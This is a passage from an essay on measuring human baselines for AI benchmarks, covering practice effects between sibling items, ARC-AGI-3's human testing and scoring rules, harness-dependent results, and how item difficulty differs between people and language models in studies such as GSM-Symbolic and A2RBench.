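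The levels also do little to place new items on some of the scales. For spatial reasoning, the estimated base is only 1.26, so the labelled level is almost no help in predicting how many people would succeed. Siblings would also usually get the same label, so the method could not detect differences within a family.

Testing a small sample from the group of interest is a safer way to extend a baseline. If 100 adults each answer 20 items from families already calibrated on students, the standard error of the adults' average ability is about 0.11 Rasch units. The evaluator can then calculate the adults' success rate on the other families, provided the items that are hard for students are also hard for adults.

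### When one sibling teaches the next

People learn during a test, and sibling problems make this easy because they share a method of solution. Someone who realizes halfway through the first of six velocity problems that leftward motion needs a minus sign may get the next five right. Their average score over all six then reflects the performance of a partly trained person.

Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004), in *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items*, measured this effect with 406 American undergraduates. Everyone took the same final test of 27 GRE mathematics questions, which the researchers had divided at random into three sets of nine. Beforehand, each student took one of six preliminary tests, also chosen at random. For each question in the final test, the preliminary test contained one of three counterparts:

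- a close variant, with the same mathematics but different names, numbers or setting (in other words, a sibling);
- a look-alike, with a similar story or figure but different mathematics;
- an unrelated question of similar difficulty from the same area of mathematics.

The table shows each group's average number of correct answers out of nine on the final test, adjusted for ability. The effect sizes, calculated from the figures in the report, compare each group with the students who had seen unrelated questions. Their unit is the standard deviation of scores after accounting for ability and background.

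| Set | Had seen unrelated questions | Had seen siblings | Had seen look-alikes | Effect of siblings | Effect of look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.92 | 6.73 | 6.32 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| B | 5.72 | 6.19 | 5.04 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| C | 5.23 | 5.65 | 4.83 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

Seeing one sibling beforehand raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points, or 0.2 Rasch units, in sets B and C, but made no significant difference in set A. General warm-up can't explain the gain, because every group had just worked through 27 questions. Half the students also read explanations of the questions they had got wrong, which had no significant effect.

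Seeing look-alikes lowered scores more than seeing siblings raised them. Students who had seen look-alikes scored 4 to 8 points below those who had seen unrelated questions, probably because some applied the earlier method where it no longer worked. Morley and colleagues suggest mixing look-alikes into a test to discourage shortcuts, but in a human baseline this would replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

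An effect of 5 points is small, but these students had seen only one sibling of each question, and GRE mathematics uses methods they had learned at school, whereas unfamiliar tasks leave more to learn. *Investigation of Practice Effects on Item Types* (Swinton, Wild and Wallmark, 1983) examined a problem much like the one evaluators face. In October 1978, the analytical questions in a new edition of the GRE were harder than trials had predicted. The trials had put these questions in the last section of the exam, and the researchers suspected that people had found them easier there because they had already practised on questions of the same type.

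To check whether practice raised GRE scores, researchers gave the same sections early to some test-takers and late to others. On a new question type with complicated directions, people who had already worked through a section of that type scored about 2.4 points higher out of 40 (6 percentage points). The gain was about 4 points for questions about logical diagrams and close to zero for ordinary logical reasoning. The GRE Board dropped the complicated-directions and logical-diagram questions in 1981. The practice questions did not share a template with the later ones, so people probably gained by getting used to the directions and format. With generated puzzles, people could learn both the format and the method for solving puzzles from that template.

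### First attempts and practised people

Giving each person only one item from each family, as in the calibration procedure, is also the safest way to prevent learning during the test from affecting the results. Before scoring starts, everyone should read the directions and try a few practice items that have the same format but come from a template outside the test. This removes most of the effect of an unfamiliar format on scores without revealing how to solve the test items.

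If there are too few people for that, each person can take two or three siblings, as long as the evaluator randomises their order and puts items from other families between them. But the average score still includes the effect of learning. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of solving the first sibling, and each sibling makes the next one 0.2 units easier. Their chances on five siblings are 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 69%. The average is 60%, which matches neither a newcomer's chance nor a practised person's.

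Because people can learn from earlier items generated from the same template, the evaluator should record the order of each person's answers and report first attempts at each template separately. Later attempts still help to estimate how much items from the same template differ, if the statistical model includes a term for how many of them the person has already seen. Telling people after each item whether they were right would speed up learning, so feedback should wait until the end unless the test is meant to measure learning.

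First attempts are not always the right comparison. The choice depends on how much experience the model has with the template:

| How the model meets the family | Matching human baseline |
|---|---|
| New template, each item in a separate session | First sibling only |
| Solved examples in the prompt | First sibling after reading the same examples |
| An agent that keeps notes between items | The same sequence of items, with results reported by position |
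| Training on items from the same template | People who have practised until their scores stop rising |

The last row applies to models like the one Deveci and colleagues trained on their own generator. If a developer won't say what was in the training data, the evaluator can report both human figures to show how much the conclusion depends on it. A practised baseline also suits claims about replacing people at work, because employees have usually done the task many times.

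### Time, pay, tools and instructions

Under a time limit, slow answers are counted as wrong. The UK Biobank reasoning test allows two minutes for 13 questions, or about nine seconds each, so a low score may mean only that someone reads slowly. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed as well as accuracy where speed matters. If the baseline is meant to measure accuracy, the evaluator can run a small pilot without a time limit, use it to set a limit that lets nearly everyone finish, and report how many people still ran out of time.

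The time limit should not include time spent reading the directions. When Swinton and colleagues split 50-minute sections of the GRE in half, people had to spend a larger share of each half on directions. Scores on some reading questions fell by about 5 or 6 percentage points, apparently because a passage had moved to the end of the section, where more people ran out of time.

Pay matters because people may not try hard when nothing depends on the result, as Bejar and colleagues suspected of their GRE volunteers. Morley and colleagues paid students $40 and promised another $10 to those who matched the score they reported from their college admission test, though in the end they paid everyone the bonus without checking. They still excluded five people who had rushed through each test in under seven minutes and got fewer than 11 of the 27 questions right. Evaluators should set exclusion rules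 in advance and base them on time or simple attention checks, because removing people for low scores alone would raise the baseline.

The generator records the right answers, so an evaluator can easily pay participants for each item they get right. Participants should learn their total earnings only at the end, because if they were paid after every item, they would learn which methods work. Bonuses also make it more tempting to ask a chatbot. This is now a serious risk with online participants working alone at home, and it could turn a human baseline into a measurement of another AI system. Supervised sessions cost more but largely prevent this.

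Which tools people should be allowed to use depends on the claim the comparison is meant to support. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same access to external tools, and they prefer to evaluate a system together with its built-in tools. If the model can run code and people have only pencil and paper, the comparison mostly measures the advantage of having a computer. Tools can also change which features make an item hard. For example, the size of the numbers matters less with a calculator. Item difficulties measured with tools therefore don't apply to testing without them, or the reverse.

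Burnell and colleagues also recommend giving people and models the same instructions, examples and response format. Otherwise a difference in scores may only show that one side had more information about what the evaluator wanted. Identical wording isn't always fairest, though, because a prompt that suits a model can confuse a person. For comparisons between models, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide recommends always using the same scoring, but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find out the best that each model can do. Applied to comparisons with people, this means giving both sides the same information about the task and the scoring, in wording that the evaluator has tried out on each.

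The same scoring program should mark both people's and models' answers. Ding and colleagues counted a model's answer as wrong if it had a formatting error. If a human marker ignores such errors in people's answers, part of the difference between people's and models' scores will come from the marking.

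## What happens if every task is tested on people instead?

An evaluator who tests every task on people has human results for each one, so there is no need to predict how hard it is for them. The model also gets exactly the same tasks as people did. But the evaluator has a limited stock of tasks, has to keep most of them secret, and needs new ones when the best models can solve them all.

The fullest example is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 as the successor to its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It consists of 135 small video games, which the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. There are no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine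 ideas from earlier ones.

A studio of developers built every game by hand, without a generator, and tried to avoid making games that resembled each other. They counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Two games from the same template would almost certainly count as too similar. Because there are no families of related games to calibrate, each game needs its own test with people.

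The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

### How the foundation tested people

Many people had already played a preview of three games online, but ARC Prize did not use their results as the baseline. Some might have played anonymously before logging in, so a recorded first attempt might not have been the player's first.

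The foundation instead invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for any special skill. Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140 for attending and another $5 for every game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, and could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. The staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Nobody told them that the games were a test for AI.

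People tried about nine games per session on average. Some rushed through, abandoning hard games to look for easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions because they seemed to have misunderstood the bonus.

The study recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, about seven per game. At least ten people tried each game that the foundation later published. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458, and neither explains the difference.

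Participants were attempting each game for the first time, but by the end of a session they had spent more than an hour learning how such games tend to work. The paper compares its official model runs to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time, but participants were in that position only for the first game of a session. Practice with an unfamiliar format helped people on the GRE and probably helped here too, while a model that starts every game afresh gets no help from earlier games.

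### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation accepted a game only if at least two people had independently completed all its levels, and it sent the others back to their developers for changes. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% figure is not a typical person's score.

On the first ARC benchmark, individual scores were close to the combined score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on its private tasks and together solved every one. For ARC-AGI-3, the difference is large. In the 25 public games, 145 of the 342 recorded plays (about 42%) ended in a full solution. One game with a low success rate had 54 plays, and the average is 45% if every game counts equally.

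The games also vary a lot in difficulty. All 10 people who tried the game r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. The private games are probably harder, because the foundation says it made them significantly more difficult for both people and AI.

Requiring at least two successes among ten players lets through some very hard games. A game that only one person in five can solve will pass 62% of the time. Such games will also look easier than they are when they pass. Their average success rate in that test will be 28% rather than 20%, because the rule removes games whose ten players happened to do badly. An unbiased figure would require a new group of players.

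In a comment on the paper, momom2 calls the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get the result it wanted. That seems too harsh, since the foundation states its rule openly and published the results for the public games. But momom2 is right that "100%" describes the selected games, not the people who played them.

More patient players might do much better than 42%, because many people seem to have given up early. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, far less than the time allowed. Players earned $5 for each completed game, so moving on from a hard one could make sense. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) gave people up to 60 minutes per game and collected 144 complete solutions from 64 people, covering all 25 public games. They kept only completed games, so their data don't give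 a success rate.

### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures whether a player finishes a game and how many actions the player takes. An action is a move that the game responds to, such as a key press or a click, so time spent thinking doesn't count.

For each level, the foundation divides a human reference number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the reference player gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level the model doesn't finish counts as zero. If h is the human reference and a is the model's number of actions, then:

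level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the maximum as 115%.)

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed. For a game with n levels, of which the model completes the first k:

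game score = min((1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1 × score 1 + … + n × score n) / (1 + … + n))

For example, a model that completes the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it uses. The total score is the average over all games.

The reference for each level comes only from people who completed that level. Those who got stuck earlier don't affect it, so a score of 100% doesn't mean "as good as the average participant".

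The published results give a rough upper limit on the average participant's score. ARC Prize lists how many levels the ten best players of each public game completed. If every completed level earned full marks, and any unlisted players completed as many levels as the lowest player listed, the average over 24 of the 25 games would be about 63%. This leaves out the game with 54 plays, because a list of ten covers too few of them. The real average must be lower, since many players needed more actions than the reference player.

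### From the second-best player to the median

The Decoder reported that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, the reference player was the second-best of ten first-time players. By late April, the foundation had switched to the median of the players who completed the level. If their number is even, it uses the slower of the two middle players.

Suppose the second-best person completes a level in 10 actions, the median person needs 20, and a model needs 40:

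| Human reference | Calculation | Model's level score |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best player, 10 actions | (10 / 40)² | 6% |
| Median player, 20 actions | (20 / 40)² | 25% |

The model's score is four times as high under the new rule, although neither the model nor the people played any differently. Without squaring, the score would have doubled, from 25% to 50%.

ARC Prize says it made the change because of luck. In at least one level, players had to choose early on, before they could know which option was better, and the wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. Comparing everyone with an unusually fast player gave that choice too much weight. The foundation also raised the cap from 100% to 115%, because a player who was far better than the reference on every level but one could still score below 100%.

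The foundation found that the two changes together raised scores by only about 0.5 percentage points, for both people and AI. Models were scoring close to zero, so even quadrupling their scores would add little. Another reason is that the two rules often select the same person. If only two or three people complete a level, the second-best of them is also the median under the foundation's definition. This is most common on the late levels, which have the largest weights.

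The choice of reference player had a small effect in spring 2026, but it would matter much more for a model that finishes every level in slightly more actions than people need. An evaluator who reports efficiency should therefore name the reference player along with the score.

### From under 1% to 100%

All the models tested at launch scored below 1%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, though only on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%.

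The difference is in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations to fit the model's input. OpenAI had argued in July that the standard harness understated what its models could do.

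Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the foundation's results of 4 December, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the standard setup with 81.2%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) had given 79%. The table also uses ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't specify the setup. Its figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapted results in Faisal's report, so its figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is probably an adapted result too.

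| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup is better for comparing models, because they all work under the same conditions. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were just thinking without having to write it down before every move. But even the standard results are probably above the average participant's. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the harder semi-private games, while the ceiling of 63% for people comes from the easier public ones.

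Models now also need fewer actions than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted harness, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize treats the number of actions as a measure of how efficiently someone learns, but it also depends on how efficiently they play once they know the rules. Liu and colleagues found that people took another 95 actions on average to finish a level after understanding all its main rules, while models with specialised harnesses took 49. People also had little reason to save actions. ARC Prize paid its participants for finishing games, and Liu and colleagues told theirs that describing their thoughts mattered more than speed.

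### Fixed sets or generated ones?

Paying participants is not the main obstacle to building a fixed set of human-tested games. If each of the 486 people came once and received about $130, payments came to roughly $63,000 before bonuses, or $470 for each of the 135 games. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost about $19,000, just under a third of the estimated payments. Developing more than 400 candidate games by hand, and redesigning the ones people couldn't solve, probably cost much more than paying participants.

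Testing each game on only a few people also gives an imprecise estimate of its difficulty. If ten people play a game and half succeed, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is about 0.6 Rasch units. Two of 12 people completed the game sp80, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 45%. These errors mostly cancel out over 55 games, so a fixed set can still support a good overall baseline. However, averaging over games does not remove the bias that comes from using the same results to select them.

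Keeping tasks secret is a more lasting problem. By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had built a harness that brought existing models to about 99% on the 25 public games, as reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The best verified score on the semi-private set was then 7.8%. The two scores come from different harnesses and different games, so the gap can't be attributed to publication alone. But the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, and it refuses to put public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

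The semi-private games could still leak, though the risk is smaller, because every test sends them to the servers of the company that made the model. The fully private games are safer only because the foundation doesn't send them to those servers, which means they can't be used to test the leading commercial models.

Secrecy also makes the human baseline hard to check. The foundation published move-by-move records for the public games, but doing the same for the private ones would give away their solutions. Outsiders can therefore check how people did only on the public games, which no longer count, and have to trust the foundation about the private ones. They can't apply the 42% to the private games either, because those are harder. Doing so would be the same mistake as comparing a model's score on new siblings with people's scores on old ones. An evaluator with a generator can publish all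 the human results for a family without revealing the items in the next run, although the published items may help developers train for the template.

Finally, a fixed set of tasks stops being useful once models can solve nearly all of them. A model first reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after the test launched, and the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will have to build new tasks and recruit people again. A generator can produce harder tasks the same day, but those need new human data too. A generator saves effort mainly before models catch up, when evaluators want to repeat a test many times at the same difficulty.

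The better choice depends on what the test is for. ARC-AGI-3 measures how people and models learn something new, and a template is poorly suited to this because anyone who has solved one sibling has little left to learn from the next. When a test repeatedly measures a known skill, such as arithmetic or logical deduction, new siblings from a calibrated family work well and don't have to stay secret.

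An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by testing the same people on a family of generated tasks and on a few secret, hand-built tasks that need the same skill. If a later model easily beats those people on the generated tasks but not on the secret ones, it may have learned the template. The secret tasks would stay useful longer than if they were the main test, because the evaluator would use them only for occasional checks.

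## Are siblings that are equally hard for people equally hard for AI models?

Siblings that are equally hard for people are often not equally hard for models. People and models make mistakes for different reasons, so a change that makes no difference to people can make an item much harder for a model, and vice versa. Human results alone therefore don't show that a family is stable for models.

For example, multiplying 4,817 by 936 on paper takes a person longer than multiplying 40 by 90, with more chances to make a mistake. Both are about equally easy for a model that can write and run a short program.

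Unfamiliar symbols can have the opposite effect. *Response* (2023) challenged a claim that OpenAI's GPT-3 could solve a broad range of analogy problems. Each puzzle showed a series of letters changing by some rule, and the solver had to apply the same rule to another series. The researchers scrambled the alphabet and gave the new order with each problem. The 121 students in the study still did well, while GPT-3 failed even simple versions. Newer models can also do worse when the symbols change.

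### Equal averages, opposite patterns

Differential item functioning usually describes groups of people, such as the boys and girls in Luxembourg's schools, but it can describe people and models too. An item functions differently if a person and a model of equal overall ability have different chances of solving it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) uses a common way to test for it, a regression that predicts each right or wrong answer from the test-taker's ability and group. In Rasch terms:

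log-odds of success = ability − difficulty − shift

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The shift applies only to models, so a shift of 1 means the item is one Rasch unit harder for a model than for an equally able person. A model that does worse by the same amount on every item has a lower ability, so the shifts show only where it does better or worse than its overall score would suggest.

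Here is an invented family in which half of the siblings have large numbers and the other half have unfamiliar symbols:

| Kind of sibling | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers, familiar symbols | 60% | 80% |
| Small numbers, unfamiliar symbols | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

The averages are equal, but each kind of sibling has a shift of about one unit, in opposite directions. If a later run has a different mix, the comparison changes although neither the people nor the model has:

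| Share of siblings with large numbers | People | Model | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 64% | People, by 12 points |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | Neither |
| 80% | 64% | 76% | Model, by 12 points |

Random draws from an unchanged generator keep the mix of siblings the same on average. But the result describes only that mix, and calibrating the family on people wouldn't reveal whether some siblings are harder for models than others.

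*Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) reports a similar pattern on a physics test about graphs of motion. ChatGPT's average scores were not very different from students' on six of the test's seven learning objectives, but its scores on individual questions often differed markedly from theirs. ChatGPT got some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, whereas the students' results were less extreme.

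### New numbers in school arithmetic

GSM-Symbolic is the best-known study of siblings in language models. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 sets of items, each with one sibling from each of 100 templates, and tested 25 models on all of them. The strongest models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers interpreted the variation as a sign that the models matched patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

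Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that scores on sets of 100 questions vary a lot by chance. If a model has an 80% chance on each question, its score on such a set has a standard deviation of 4 points. The table makes the same calculation for four models:

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation between sets | Expected from chance alone |
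|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1% | 3.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |

The scores varied less than the simple calculation predicts, probably because the calculation treats all templates as equally hard. Fifty draws with a standard deviation of 3 points typically span about 13 points, so the gap for Gemma2-9B isn't surprising.

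But this doesn't show that the siblings were equally hard for the models. Except for o1-mini and o1-preview, the models always chose the most likely next word, so they should have answered the same item the same way every time. Any chance variation in their scores came from which siblings were in the set. A model that solves 90% of a template's siblings and always fails the same 10% would produce this kind of variation.

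Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their view similarly, arguing that people should solve either all of a question's siblings or none, depending on whether they truly understand the question. Ivanova and colleagues object that people also make arithmetic slips. To rule out such slips, Mirzadeh and colleagues looked at siblings in which only the names had changed. Gemma2-9B still failed some renamed versions of questions it had solved.

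They believe people would hardly vary on such simple problems, but they didn't test anyone. That is plausible for easy sums on paper. It isn't true of templates in general, since changing "right" to "left" raised the engineering students' error rate by 28 percentage points.

The second dispute is about average scores. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original questions was higher than the average on the siblings, often by more than one standard deviation. This could be because the original answers leaked or because the siblings are harder. In the paper's example template, the original question has 62 toys, while the siblings have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of different sizes and estimated that the larger numbers would lower its score on this template by 4.5 points. Its actual drop over all templates was 5.9 points.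 For Llama-3-8B, the estimated effect was only 0.8 points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined all the templates and found that the siblings contain larger numbers overall. They retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that, like the family models for people, allows each template its own difficulty. Only eight models did significantly worse on the siblings, even without a correction for testing 20 models. In four of the eight, the difference was no longer significant after allowing for the size of the numbers. (The other 12 models may have had smaller drops, which are hard to detect with only 100 original questions.)

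Długosz and colleagues also asked the eight models to write a Python function to calculate the answer, and a computer then ran the function. With the original prompt, in which the models worked through the sums in words, the size of the numbers had a significant effect on four of them. With the Python prompt, it had a significant effect on none. So number size can be a radical for a model without tools and an incidental for the same model with them, much as it is for people with and without calculators.

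The larger numbers would probably make the siblings harder for people working on paper too, so human results on the original questions would be a poor baseline for the siblings. *LPDS* keeps the same number ranges, so its items probably have the same problem.

### New symbols for the same rule

In *A2RBench*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a generator for pattern puzzles and tested both people and models on them. A language model invents a rule and writes one program that applies it and another that reverses it. The generator keeps the rule only if the second program restores every input. The test-taker sees example inputs and outputs, works out the rule and applies it to a new input. One rule, for example, divides a grid into two-by-two blocks and swaps the top-right and bottom-left cells of each block.

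The puzzles use sequences (1D), grids (2D) or cubes (3D). "Semantic" rules need outside knowledge, such as the order of the chemical elements, while "symbolic" rules depend only on arrangement. Each symbolic puzzle also has a remapped form that keeps the rule but replaces every symbol with another, such as 0 with a. This technique comes from *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025). It can also rename only the operators or only the values they act on, to show which kind of symbol a model depends on.

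The full benchmark has 351 symbolic puzzles in each form. These are the results for five of the 14 models:

| Model | Original symbols | Remapped symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.3% | 34.8% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 23.6% | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.2% | 22.8% | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.2% | 32.5% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.8% | 17.1% | −0.3 |

Whether siblings are equally hard may depend on the model. New symbols made the puzzles harder for GPT-5 by roughly 0.8 Rasch units but made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by about 16 puzzles, which could be due to chance, especially as the 351 puzzles are variations on only 36 rules. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the original symbols and 11 points lower on the remapped ones, so a change that should be incidental reversed their order.

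Ma and colleagues compared people with AI on 108 tasks: 36 semantic puzzles, 36 symbolic puzzles, and the same 36 symbolic puzzles with remapped symbols. Five doctoral students in computer science, five computer science undergraduates and five other undergraduates each did all 108 without a time limit. The doctoral students scored 68.5%, the computer science undergraduates 48.3% and the other undergraduates 25.2%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.8%, well above the last group. The headline result compares Gemini 3 Pro only with the doctoral students.

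The paper's human score of 56.9% for symbolic tasks combines both forms of each puzzle, so it doesn't show whether the new symbols made the puzzles harder for people. Separate scores might not show this either, because everyone saw both forms, and a person who had worked out the rule from one could apply it to the other. A clean test would give each person only one form of each puzzle, chosen at random.

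Five people per group are enough to show that the doctoral students did much better than Gemini 3 Pro, but little else. If individual scores within a group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the group's average extends about 12 points either way. The computer science undergraduates' 8.5-point lead over the model could then easily be due to chance. Testing the same five undergraduates on more tasks wouldn't make them more representative of other undergraduates.

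The breakdown by type of puzzle would be more interesting, but the paper contradicts itself:

| | 1D | 2D | 3D | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human", in the comparison with the model | 72.2% | 63.9% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Doctoral students, in the results by group | 94.4% | 88.3% | 22.8% | 68.5% |
| Computer science undergraduates | 88.9% | 46.1% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| Other undergraduates | 61.7% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 25.2% |
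| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 39.8% |

The first two rows should be identical. If the results by group are right, Gemini 3 Pro was 39 points behind the computer science undergraduates on sequences and 26 points ahead on cubes, a larger reversal than in the invented example. If the other figures are right, people had roughly the same advantage on all three types. The totals agree, so an evaluator can use the overall scores but not the breakdown.

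Factors other than difficulty may also partly explain Gemini 3 Pro's low score. On the full benchmark, Ma and colleagues classify 39.7% of its results as "collapse", which covers formatting errors and breakdowns in reasoning. If that is a share of all attempts, the model got about 68% of the rest right. Hard puzzles may have caused some of the collapses, but evaluators should still count unusable answers separately before concluding that an item is harder for a model than for people.

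### How much siblings vary for newer models

For each rule, A2RBench also has up to nine further siblings with new inputs. Averaged over all models, accuracy on the fourth sibling was 54.8%, nearly three times as high as on the original puzzle. Many of the fourth siblings were probably easy for people too, because the generator's instructions for them specify edge cases such as empty structures. Ma and colleagues find the high accuracy paradoxical because they measure complexity by how poorly an input compresses, which makes the fourth siblings the most complex. But the compressed files are more than four times as large as the inputs, which happens only when an input is very short.

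*OpenThoughts* (2025) reports variation that is harder to explain. It tested reasoning models trained on stronger models' worked answers, using six versions of a short problem about a girl called Alice and her friends. The models' success rates varied greatly, even though the solution has the same structure in every version.

Translations are siblings in a looser sense, because the question stays the same while the wording changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested models for differential item functioning between English and ten other languages on school mathematics problems. On average, 48.3% of the items differed significantly in difficulty, after allowing for the models' overall ability in each language. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 1.14 Rasch units. Some of that is estimation error, which doesn't cancel out when the signs are ignored.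 A bilingual person would probably notice much less difference, but this is an untested guess.

A change can even make an item easier for people and harder for models. Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and made small changes that removed the difficulty. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some ingenuity. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

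The leading models of mid-2025 and earlier did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions, often because they repeated the reasoning for the original. Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the easy versions with a new setting, such as football fans who change teams. Every model did better on these, so the models could follow the logic and had failed because the easy versions resembled famous puzzles. A generator that fills a number slot in a famous puzzle could easily produce such siblings by accident.

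### Do people and models still find the same things hard?

Siblings that are equally hard for people are mostly equally hard for AI models over a wide range of difficulty. Romero and colleagues argue that people's and models' errors are correlated if difficulty is measured well. They cite Zhou and colleagues, whose 2024 benchmark ReliabilityBench includes simple tasks such as additions and anagrams at many levels of difficulty. As the items got harder, the AI models' success rates fell along an S-shaped curve like that of the Rasch model. But Zhou and colleagues also found that the AI models of that time still made mistakes on easy items, so users couldn't rely on them completely at any level of difficulty.

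Item difficulty for people and for models can correlate strongly across a whole benchmark even if it correlates weakly among siblings. Suppose the shifts in difficulty between people and models have a standard deviation of 0.7 Rasch units. If the benchmark's items have a standard deviation of 2 units for people, the two difficulties would correlate at 0.94. Within a family whose siblings have a standard deviation of only 0.3 units for people, the same shifts would lower the correlation to 0.39. Human data could then be used to predict that a 10-digit addition will be harder for the model than a 2-digit one, but would be little help in predicting which of two 4-digit additions it will fail.

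Better models don't necessarily match human item difficulty more closely. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites research in which smaller models sometimes matched it better than larger ones did.

An evaluator can easily give a model hundreds of siblings from each family and several attempts at each, which separates siblings that are hard for the model from ones it failed by chance. If the evaluator has saved the slot values, the regression used to find differences between people and models can also show which slots cause them.

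### When the model has practised

A model can't recall answers to newly generated items, but it may have trained on thousands of their siblings. Reasoning Gym, a library of generated tasks for training models, has its own version of GSM-Symbolic, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses that version as one task in a study of training methods. A high score on new GSM-Symbolic items may therefore come from training on the templates.

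Models improve with practice partly because they learn the format, as people taking the GRE did. Ma and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 673 of their generated puzzles and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. Its score rose from 16.4% to 34.1%, but the share of answers in the required format also rose, from 13.5% to almost 100%. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, correct formatting rose from 29% to 100%, while accuracy rose only from 9.2% to 13.2%.

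Training on one family of tasks doesn't always improve a model's performance on harder families. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 items from templates with one extra clause. It then did slightly better on other templates of that kind but worse on templates with two extra clauses. By contrast, Deveci and colleagues' small model improved a lot on new items from the same generator that produced its training items.

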